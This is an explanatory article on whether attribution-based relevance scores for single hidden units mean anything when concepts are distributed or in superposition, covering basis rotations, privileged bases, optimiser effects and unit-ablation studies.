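# Whether relevance scores for single neurons are meaningful when concepts are spread over many neurons

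## What is a relevance score for a hidden unit, and what makes a representation distributed?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. Each hidden layer computes a list of numbers from the layer before it, and each position in that list is a unit. A unit is usually a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a nonlinearity, often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the natural unit is a channel, a small filter that the network applies at every position of the image to produce a grid of values. The activation vector, a, lists the values of all units in one layer for one input, and a_j is the activation of unit j.

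Attribution methods divide the credit for a single output number, such as an image classifier's score for "basketball", among the quantities that went into it. Their best-known uses are heatmaps that mark which input pixels mattered. The same methods can also give each hidden unit inside the network a relevance score, which is its share of the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, scored the 5,484 filters of an image classifier and found that, for any given image, 5 to 10 of them account for the classification.

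Whether a list of five or ten filters explains anything depends on what the filters represent. Networks often spread one concept over many units and use one unit for several concepts, and researchers disagree about what a single unit's relevance score means in those cases.

### How the methods arrive at a score

For most of the common methods the score of unit j is a product:

score of unit j = a_j × c_j

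The sensitivity vector c has one entry per unit, which measures how strongly the output responds to that unit. Suppose a layer has two units with activations a = (3, 1), and the output is a_1 + a_2. The output rises by one whenever either unit rises by one, so c = (1, 1), and the scores a_i c_i are 3 and 1. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, call c the "context vector" and show that several methods share this form. The methods differ in how they obtain c.

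Gradient times activation is the simplest relevance score. Its c is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations at the given input, so c_j is the rate at which the output changes when unit j's activation changes slightly.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients for input features. Instead of using that one gradient, the method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline (a neutral starting point, such as a black image) to the actual values. It then multiplies this average by the change from the baseline, which is a_j when the baseline is zero.

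Conductance, the method of Dhamdhere and colleagues, moves the input along a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and adds up how much of the output's change flows through unit j. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that this equals integrated gradients on the hidden layer, taken along the path the activations follow as the input changes. The counterpart of c_j is therefore the unit's conductance divided by the total change in its activation, where that change is not zero.

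*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from the output. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its value. Dividing the relevance that arrives at unit j by a_j gives c_j. In the small example, unit 1 contributes three quarters of the output of 4 and unit 2 contributes one quarter, so LRP also gives 3 and 1.

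LRP is a family of rules, and the choice of rule changes c. One variant adds a small term to the denominator to damp noise, and another gives extra weight to positive contributions. For transformers, the architecture of most current language models, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that treat some parts of the computation as constants in the backward pass, including the attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the others. Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over all combinations of the other units, do not reduce to a_j × c_j, and Chormai and colleagues need an approximation to express them in that form.

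A channel has one activation per image position. Dhamdhere and colleagues add up the conductances of these activations and call the sum the filter's conductance.

### Conservation

The scores 3 and 1 add up to the output, 4. This property is called conservation, or completeness. Without it, we could not call a score a unit's "share" of the output, since shares should add up to the whole.

The scores that integrated gradients and conductance give to one layer add up to F(x) − F(x'), the output on the actual input minus the output on the baseline. Under most LRP rules, the scores add up to the output itself, as long as the neurons have no biases (constants that a neuron adds to its weighted sum). Adding a bias of 1 to the example raises the output to 5, but the two units still get 3 and 1, and LRP assigns the remaining 1 to the bias.

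Gradient times activation conserves the output only in special cases, such as networks where doubling the activations doubles the output (for example, ReLU networks without biases). In other cases, the scores can add up to too little or too much. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though the output is 1 only because x was raised from 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct total of 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the opposite problem, which they call overshooting. If the output is max(a − 1, 0) and a is 1.5, the output is 0.5 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation gives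 the unit a score of 1.5, three times the output.

Conservation fixes only the total, though. A method could give everything to one arbitrary unit and still conserve.

### Polysemantic units, distributed representations and superposition

Used in this way, all these methods score individual units. Paul Smolensky argued in 1986 that the high-level concepts with which a network computes need not correspond to individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same point.

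An activation vector can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A concept can have a direction in that space, and a feature here means a direction that someone proposes represents one concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if the activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. They think there is good evidence for the hypothesis that neural networks have linear representations, but they admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.

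A basis is a set of directions used to write an activation vector as coordinates. The unit basis has one direction per unit. In some layers this basis is privileged, meaning that the architecture singles it out, usually by applying a nonlinearity to each coordinate separately. A transformer's feed-forward blocks (MLPs) multiply their input by a matrix, apply a nonlinearity to each coordinate, and multiply the result by another matrix. The values right after the nonlinearity, called the MLP activations, have a privileged basis. The values after the last matrix, called the MLP outputs, do not, and neither does the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. For this reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "neuron" for the MLP activations. Here, "unit" means a coordinate of any of these layers.

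Gurnee and colleagues also set out a scheme for three terms that people commonly confuse.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in a small language model fires on "prime factors", the fragment "International Coven" and many other phrases. Whether concepts are unrelated is a matter of judgement, since a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons may simply represent cutlery.

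A concept has a distributed representation when its direction combines several units. The representation can be sparse, with perhaps two to five neurons, or involve the whole layer. In the same study, three neurons respond to the phrase "social security". Each is polysemantic, but the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed.

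Superposition means that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions, and when each feature was rarely present, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers as each neighbour at about 0.31 of full strength. This interference adds little to the network's error because rare features seldom occur together.

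Researchers can show that a unit is polysemantic by studying that unit alone, and that a concept's representation is distributed by studying that concept alone. To prove superposition, which is a property of the whole layer, they have to identify more features than the layer has dimensions.

If a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must respond to more than one feature, so superposition produces polysemantic units. But a network can also have polysemantic units without superposition. Suppose a layer of two units encodes two unrelated concepts, A along the direction (1, 1) and B along (1, −1). There are only as many concepts as units, and their directions are orthogonal, so there is no superposition. Yet unit 1 rises with both A and B, while unit 2 rises with A and falls with B. Both units are polysemantic and both concepts are distributed because the concept directions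 don't align with the unit axes. This is expected in a layer without a privileged basis, where nothing encourages concepts to align with units. It is more surprising in MLP activations, where concepts that share a neuron also share its nonlinearity and interfere with each other.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe a layer of a hundred neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The layer has superposition and polysemantic units, but a single neuron represents each feature, so no feature's representation is distributed in the plain sense.

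Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most widely used attempt to find the directions that represent concepts. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which has many more entries than there are units. Each entry is an SAE feature and can have a relevance score, just as a unit can.

### Three things "meaningful" can mean

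Calling a unit's relevance score meaningful may mean that it is well defined, that it is causally accurate, or that it can be read as credit for a single concept.

A well-defined score does not change when the network is rewritten without changing the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues make a version of this an axiom, implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that give the same output on every input get the same attributions. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy the axiom because of the chain rule. LRP does not, because it replaces gradients with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. But the axiom concerns input features, which any two equivalent networks share, whereas hidden units are part of the implementation. Rotating a layer's axes and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate replaces the units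 without changing the function, so the axiom alone does not guarantee that a hidden unit's score is well defined.

A relevance score is causally accurate if it matches how the output changes when someone changes the unit. The standard intervention is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input (this last is also called activation patching). A faithfulness test compares the scores with the effects of ablation, either for single units or for a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly carries out a task. For the output a_1 + a_2, they match exactly, since setting unit 1 to zero lowers the output from 4 to 1, and this drop of 3 equals the unit's score.

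When the output is a nonlinear function of the units, a unit's relevance score can differ from the effect of ablating it, even if the scores are conserved, meaning that they add up to the output. Suppose the output is the smaller of two activations, an example that Sundararajan and colleagues use for another purpose. With a = (3, 1) the output is 1, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline assigns all of it to unit 2. Setting either unit to zero reduces the output to 0, so each ablation has an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, while conserved scores must add up to 1, so no conserving method can predict both effects.

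Measurements on real networks also show that a score that conserves does not necessarily predict the effects of ablation better than one that does not. On 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten filters with the highest conductance and compared several scores with the effect of ablating each filter alone. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the ablation effects, while gradient times activation, which does not conserve, had a correlation of 0.92. They had expected this because ablating one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient with a large step. Shrikumar and colleagues ablated a tenth of a layer's neurons together in a small digit classifier and found that integrated gradients and a plain gradient score had nearly identical errors.

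Gradients may not be good enough in general, because a method's accuracy on one architecture is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. On a grammatical task in GPT-2 Large, an older language model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance scores for MLP outputs with the results of activation patching. The correlation was 0.006 for gradient-based scores and 0.956 for their LRP-based scores. They summed the scores over all the coordinates of an MLP output, so these correlations apply to whole components and don't directly measure accuracy for single units.

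Neither invariance nor ablation is enough to justify reading a unit's score as credit for a concept. In the earlier layer with concept A along (1, 1) and B along (1, −1), the activation vector (3, 1) is two parts A and one part B, so the 3 on unit 1 consists of 2 from A and 1 from B. With the output a_1 + a_2, the unit's score of 3 predicts exactly what zeroing the unit does, but it is not the credit due to either concept. Sharing a unit need not always be this harmful. In the imagined layer of Python and romance neurons, one could usually tell which concept produced the score on a given input, because hardly any text is both.

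## Is a unit's score the same if the network is written in other coordinates?

We can write a hidden layer's activation vector in different coordinates without changing the vector itself. The unit basis, which has one axis per neuron, is one choice. If other choices describe the network equally well but lead to different relevance scores, then a unit's score depends partly on the choice of axes.

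### The score of a direction

Chormai and colleagues score new axes using what they call a virtual layer. It rotates the activation vector onto the new axes and immediately rotates it back, so the network's output does not change. Between the two rotations, the activations are expressed in the new coordinates, which an attribution method can score like any other hidden units.

Let u be a direction, written as a list of numbers with length 1. The activation vector's coordinate along u is the dot product u·a, which is the sum of u_j a_j over all units. If the activation vector moves a small distance along u, unit j changes by u_j times that distance, and the output changes by the sum of u_j c_j times that distance. The output's sensitivity along u is therefore u·c. Multiplying the coordinate by the sensitivity gives

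score of direction u = (u·a)(u·c)

When u is the axis of unit j, this becomes a_j × c_j again. The formula holds for gradient times activation and for integrated gradients from a zero baseline, since a straight line from zero to a stays straight in any coordinates. It also holds for LRP if LRP first computes relevance for the original units and then uses its simplest rule to pass that relevance on to the new coordinates.

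The directions in an orthonormal basis have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The scores over any such basis add up to a·c, because the dot product of two vectors is the same in all of them. A rotation therefore changes how the layer's total is split among coordinates but not the total itself, so a method that conserves the output in the unit basis also conserves it in every rotated basis. The summed MLP scores of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues likewise do not depend on the choice of axes, which matters only when someone splits such a sum into single coordinates.

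### One total, many splits

In the small example, a = (3, 1) and c = (1, 1), so the total is 4. The figures below are calculated from that example and do not come from any published experiment.

| Rotation of the axes | First direction's score | Second direction's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (the unit basis) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 45° | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| about −13.3° | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| about 31.7° | 4.24 | −0.24 | 4 |

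At 45 degrees the first axis points along c. The second axis is at right angles to c, so moving along it doesn't change the output, and its score is zero. At −13.3 degrees each direction's score is half the output. At 31.7 degrees one direction's score is larger than the whole output and the other's is negative, although both units had positive scores.

To find the limits for any a and c, write |a| and |c| for their lengths. If u makes an angle α with a and β with c, its score is |a||c| cos α cos β. For a direction in the plane of a and c, the product of the cosines is half the sum of cos(α − β) and cos(α + β). The difference α − β is fixed by the angle between a and c, and it contributes a·c/2 to the score. The sum α + β changes as u turns, and it contributes anything from −|a||c|/2 to |a||c|/2. So the score of a single direction can be anything from

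(a·c − |a||c|)/2 to (a·c + |a||c|)/2

Directions that point partly out of the plane have scores closer to zero, so their scores also fall within these limits. In the example, |a||c| is the square root of 20, about 4.47, and the limits are −0.24 and 4.24. The direction halfway between a and c has the highest score.

The range is much wider when a and c are nearly at right angles, which is common for vectors with thousands of coordinates. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, one direction can score 5.5 times the layer's total while another scores −4.5 times the total.

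How concentrated the scores are also depends on the basis. If the first axis points along a, every other coordinate of a is zero, so one direction gets the whole total. Some other rotations spread the total evenly over all coordinates. To find one, we can take a direction that scores above the average and another that scores below it, and rotate the pair within their plane. After 90 degrees they have swapped scores, so at some angle in between, the first scores exactly the average. We then fix that direction and repeat with the rest until all directions have the same score.

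A short list of high-scoring coordinates on a single input is weak evidence that the network relies on only a few things. The evidence is stronger if one fixed basis gives short lists on many different inputs, because an axis that points along one input's activation vector usually won't point along another's.

Even these limits no longer hold when the axes are not at right angles. For example, a = (3, 1) has coordinates −7 and 10 along the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The sensitivities are 1 and 1.1, so the scores are −7 and 11, which still add up to 4.

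### What a ReLU rules out

A different split would matter little if the rotated network were artificial, and the virtual layer does add two matrices that the original network doesn't have. A stricter test is whether the existing weights can absorb the rotation. If they can, the two networks have the same architecture and give the same output on every input, so there is no reason to treat one as more real than the other.

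*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which matrices one can apply before a layer's elementwise nonlinearity and undo with another matrix after it. If the layer has no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix qualifies. With a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, the matrix can only reorder the units. With ReLU, it can reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number.

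A numerical example shows why a rotation fails. Suppose a pair of ReLU units receives the values (1, −1) on one input and (1, −2) on another. The ReLUs turn the negative values into zero, so the layer outputs (1, 0) both times. If we first rotate these values by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), and the ReLUs output (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). To restore the original network, the next layer would need a matrix that maps both of these outputs to (1, 0). No matrix can do that, because the second output is 1.5 times the first and any matrix would keep that ratio.

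Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on small convolutional image classifiers. They randomly reordered and rescaled the weights just before a ReLU, or applied a random rotation to them. Then they froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The networks lost much less accuracy after the reordering and rescaling than after the rotation.

The rewritings that ReLU allows, reordering and rescaling units, don't change the scores. Reordering gives unit 5 a new number but the same score. In the small example, doubling the incoming weights and bias of unit 1 raises its activation from 3 to 6, and halving its outgoing weights lowers its gradient from 1 to 0.5, so the product is still 3. Unlike ranking by the product, ranking ReLU units by activation or gradient size alone therefore depends on an arbitrary scale.

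This protection applies only to a network of fixed width. If we replace unit 1 with two identical copies and halve the outgoing weights of each, the function stays the same, but each copy scores 1.5. A unit's score after a ReLU is therefore well defined for a given architecture, but not for the function alone.

Elhage and colleagues suggest in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a privileged basis may encourage features to line up with its axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether the activation function is enough to cause this alignment. The experiments used small autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) with activation functions that single out directions other than the unit axes. One network applied tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity, along 48 chosen directions in a layer of 24 units.

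After training, the activation vectors clustered around the chosen directions, or pointed directly away from them, and showed no preference for the unit axes. Bird used gradient descent with momentum and made other choices that favour no axes, so the activation function is the likely cause. The networks were small, but the result suggests that the standard axes are special only because nonlinearities usually act on them.

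### Rotating the residual stream

No nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream. Every block reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that these matrices can absorb any rotation of the stream.

If we apply a rotation Q to the embedding matrix, which turns words into vectors, and to every matrix that writes to the stream, the stream carries the rotated vector. If we then multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by the inverse of Q, each block receives the same numbers as before. Q has to be the same at every layer because the stream is a running sum, and vectors can only be added if they use the same axes.

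The only other operation on the stream is normalisation, which keeps its values in a stable range. One version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. In practice, normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, and the older LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates. Both operations depend on the axes, so SliceGPT first folds them into the neighbouring matrices.

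*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses such rotations to help store the numbers in a language model with only 4 bits each, which works badly when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. A suitable random rotation of the stream spreads the large values over all coordinates without changing the model's output. After rounding to 4 bits, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 99 per cent of its performance on tasks it received without examples.

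Before the rounding, the original and rotated models compute the same function, but a residual coordinate has a different score in each. If two residual coordinates had the values 3 and 1, one version of the model would give scores of 3 and 1, and a version rotated by 45 degrees would give 4 and 0. The claim that coordinate 1 contributed 3 would be true of only one version. Scores on residual coordinates therefore depend on the axes used to store the weights, which are a matter of convention.

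QuaRot also shows that this freedom does not extend to the MLP activations. Rotating them requires an extra operation every time the model runs. The last matrix of the block can absorb the inverse rotation, but the nonlinearity prevents the earlier matrices from absorbing the rotation itself.

A direction in the residual stream can still have a well-defined score if the network's weights or its data determine that direction. One example is the direction that the final matrix uses to predict the word "Paris". Rotating the stream also rotates this direction, along with a and c, so both dot products in its score stay the same.

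Some variants of LRP treat positive and negative contributions differently, and a coordinate's contribution can change sign when the axes rotate. With these variants, rewriting the network in other coordinates can change the sensitivity vector by more than a rotation, so even the score of a well-defined direction may change.

The places where researchers score units differ in which rewritings are free:

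| Where the unit sits | Rewritings that keep the function | Effect on a unit's score (activation times gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | Reordering, and positive rescaling with ReLU | None, apart from the unit's number |
| Convolutional channels after a ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | None, apart from the channel's number |
| MLP outputs | Any rotation of the whole residual stream | Changes the split, keeps the total |
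| Residual stream | Any rotation of the whole stream | Changes the split, keeps the total |

MLP outputs share the axes of the residual stream, which are chosen by convention, whereas the architecture fixes the basis of MLP activations. Studies that compare circuit sizes for the two are therefore also comparing different kinds of basis.

Convolutional channels form a privileged basis where a ReLU acts on them, so the objection that a rotated network would have done as well doesn't apply to the short lists of important filters in the experiments of Dhamdhere and colleagues. But some image networks add a block's output to a running sum with no activation function afterwards, and no nonlinearity there singles out the channels of the sum. Layers joined by such sums also have to share any reordering or rescaling. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of a channel, singles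 out the channel axes even without a ReLU.

### Concentrating importance on purpose

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing its least important units. This works poorly when importance is spread over many units, so some methods first choose a basis in which importance is concentrated in a few units.

SliceGPT uses principal component analysis to choose new axes, orders them by how much of the activations' size they capture, and deletes the last ones. It removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model while keeping 99 per cent of its performance on tasks prompted without examples. Because each block gets its own rotation, some rotations can't be merged into existing weights, so the sliced model needs some extra matrices.

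Ning and Rangaraju (2025), in *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance*, tried the same idea on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier. ReLU would have prevented the rotation, so they replaced it with an activation function that splits the layer into two parts and rescales each part by a single factor that depends only on the lengths of the two parts. Each part can then be rotated freely within itself, and the neighbouring weights absorb the rotation. They also replaced max-pooling with averaging.

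Before any pruning, the new network was 4.52 per cent less accurate than the ReLU version. But rotating it before pruning raised the share of parameters that Ning and Rangaraju could reliably remove without retraining from roughly 30 per cent to 70 per cent. The rotation did not change the function the network computed, so counting the important coordinates in the original basis would have greatly understated how compressible the network was.

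They measure a coordinate's importance by the size of its activations over many images, which is not the same as its relevance to an output. Chormai and colleagues instead choose directions that maximise relevance. In both cases, the best result any rotation can achieve depends only on the network and the data, while the result in a particular basis also depends on that basis. SliceGPT also shows that concentration is not always an illusion. It needs axes that work for a whole body of text, and it could not delete so many of them with so little loss in performance if the activations used every direction equally.

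### Training can make some residual coordinates unusual

If the residual axes were completely arbitrary, a large feature should spread over many coordinates. Tim Dettmers found that it often does not. In large transformers, a few residual coordinates can have values up to 20 times larger than those of the rest.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied these outliers in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates had outliers at some point in the test text. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how often a set of numbers contains extreme values and should be 3 if features point in random directions. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they expressed the same activations in randomly rotated axes.

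They then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its performance, so the finished model does not depend on its special axes to run. In the most informative experiment, they trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. These models learned as well as the original. With one shared rotation, the outliers appeared in the axes where the blocks did their computation, and the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. With a different rotation at every connection, the outliers nearly disappeared.

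Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that the cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights, but said they had not proved it. Adam divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Gradient descent moves along (3, 1), but Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). If we turn the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, Adam's step follows the gradient.

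Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, worked out which optimisers follow the same path when the coordinates are rotated. Gradient descent and a newer optimiser called Muon do, but Adam's path stays the same only when the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Under gradient descent the pairs remained indistinguishable, while under Adam they separated at the first step. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that control what each head attends to differed by 56 per cent. The experiment shows that Adam can break this kind of symmetry, but it does not directly explain the outliers in the residual stream, because the rotations were inside attention heads.

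Caples and Neuhaus (2024) give more direct evidence in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They reproduced the outliers in a language model with 12 million parameters. When they trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, the residual stream no longer had a privileged basis.

It is less clear whether the outliers do anything useful. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to store at low precision, reviews earlier experiments and concludes that the outliers are mostly by-products of the optimiser. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they help to rescale other values, and that transformers need this rescaling to train well. Models whose architecture was changed to provide the rescaling in another way had much smaller activations, even though they were still trained with Adam.

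These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A network might need very large values along some direction without needing that direction to lie on a coordinate axis. The kurtosis test would not detect such a direction if it were spread over all the coordinates, so the rotated models of Elhage, Lasenby and Olah may have had one. On this reading, the architecture makes large values necessary, and Adam places them on the axes.

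Outliers involve only a small share of the coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the axes as a whole are special in 12 language models. They recorded how each coordinate responded to 627 sentences and matched it with the most similar coordinate in another model. On sentences not used for matching, the average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 in the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small, but the original axes scored higher in every comparison. Some other rotations gave considerably higher correlations than the original axes, so the researchers call the axes "partially canonical".

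*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), a smaller study, emphasises that training still leaves some freedom in a network's coordinates. Oskin trained 12-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting points, then aligned them by the directions their final matrices read. After alignment, the directions that represented concepts in the middle layers were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than those of unrelated models. Angles near 90 degrees are normal for random directions in a space with many dimensions, so this result mainly shows that nothing forced the models to use the same directions. Oskin also inserted 13 different fixed rotations into such models, over 25 training runs, and the models reached the same quality whichever rotation they had.

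A residual coordinate can therefore be unusual even though the function the network computes does not determine its relevance score. An outlier coordinate with a large activation may rank high on a list of scores, but applying QuaRot's rotation spreads that activation over hundreds of coordinates without changing any prediction. The outlier is worth studying to explain how this particular set of weights came about, but researchers who want to know what the model computes should not treat its coordinate as they would a neuron after a ReLU.

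### A well-defined score can still mix concepts

A unit's score need not concern one concept, even after a ReLU, where the architecture fixes the axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis only a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. Take a ReLU unit whose activation is the strength of "cat" plus the strength of "car" in an image, with a sensitivity of 1. It scores 3 on a picture with a cat of strength 3, a picture with a car of strength 3, and a street scene with a cat of strength 1 and a car of strength 2. Every permitted rewriting of the network gives the same score of 3 for all three pictures, so the score does not show which picture produced it.

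## Do trained networks place concepts on single units?

The unit that responds to both cats and cars is an invented example, so it doesn't show how common such units are in trained networks. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes training more likely to place concepts on single units but doesn't guarantee it. Researchers who compared units with other directions in the same layer have usually found units easier to interpret than random directions but harder to interpret than directions learned from data.

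### Units and random directions

Early researchers interpreted a unit by looking at the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same with random directions. For each direction, they picked the images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with it, then looked for a shared feature. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The image classifier AlexNet gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that units are no better than random directions for finding such features, and that meaning lies in the whole space of activations.

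Their evidence was rows of images that they judged by eye, without independent raters or scores. The test is also easy to pass. MNIST has only ten kinds of digit, so the few images that score highest along almost any direction are likely to look alike.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a measurement in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each of about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, wheels or the colour red. For each unit, they found the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. The score was the area of their overlap divided by the area of their union. A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, a low threshold that two regions of equal size reach when they share about 8 per cent of their area.

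They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotated layer had detectors for 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's accuracy did not depend on it. If interpretable directions were equally common everywhere, the number of concepts with detectors should have stayed about the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

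The labels were less reliable in early layers. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37 per cent in the first. They accepted 91 per cent of human-written labels in the last layer and 82 per cent in the first.

The rotation experiment also does not show that each unit responds to only one concept. When a unit detected several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match, so a polysemantic unit could still count as a detector. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described hidden units that respond to a variety of concepts. The image that most activated one of them was a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

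### What happens when a selective unit is removed

A unit can match a concept well and still contribute little to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units most selective for one class are also the most important to the network. Their selectivity index takes a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, subtracts its average on all other classes, and divides by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5.

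Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's test loss rose. They then compared this rise with the unit's selectivity for whole classes. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, selective channels were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying a network through its selective units may be misleading, but said it was unclear whether the result extends to selectivity for features.

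Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), three of whom had worked on *Network Dissection*, replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They argued that overall accuracy hides the damage that removing a unit does to particular classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

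For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Selective units tended to cause the largest of these losses, even though Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage. A unit's largest loss across the 365 classes will be fairly big partly by chance, since each class had only 200 test images. But Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, by rotating the layer, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back, and the largest single-class losses were smaller. This result supports Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment without relying on concept labels.

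A single unit need not carry a whole class. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of units made almost no difference. Training also affects how concentrated the information is. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to a layer, which switches off random units during training, removing any one unit from that layer did much less damage to specific classes.

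Removing single units can also mislead, because removing one may do nothing if another carries the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this redundancy could explain why studies that remove units disagree, and adds that such studies cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases it made them worse.

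This is compatible with the findings of Zhou and colleagues. One network may depend on its bed unit even if another could learn to recognise bedrooms without one. A relevance score describes a particular trained network, so the experiments on ordinary networks matter more for judging whether such scores are meaningful.

### Units and learned directions

A random rotation is a weak baseline because its directions are chosen at random. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) searched for better directions with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar activation vectors. The centre of each group gives a direction.

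They scored a direction by how similar its five most activating images are, using another neural network to measure similarity. They validated this measure by using it to predict people's choices in an earlier experiment on units. Agreement was at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was reasonable only in early layers. They therefore restricted their main analysis to one early layer of a ResNet50, a common image classifier. The K-means directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units. Directions from an SAE also scored higher than the units, but by a smaller margin.

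Klindt and colleagues also added together the activations in each pair of units. Most sums were less interpretable than the better unit of the pair, but a sizable fraction were more interpretable. We would expect this if some concepts were spread over two units.

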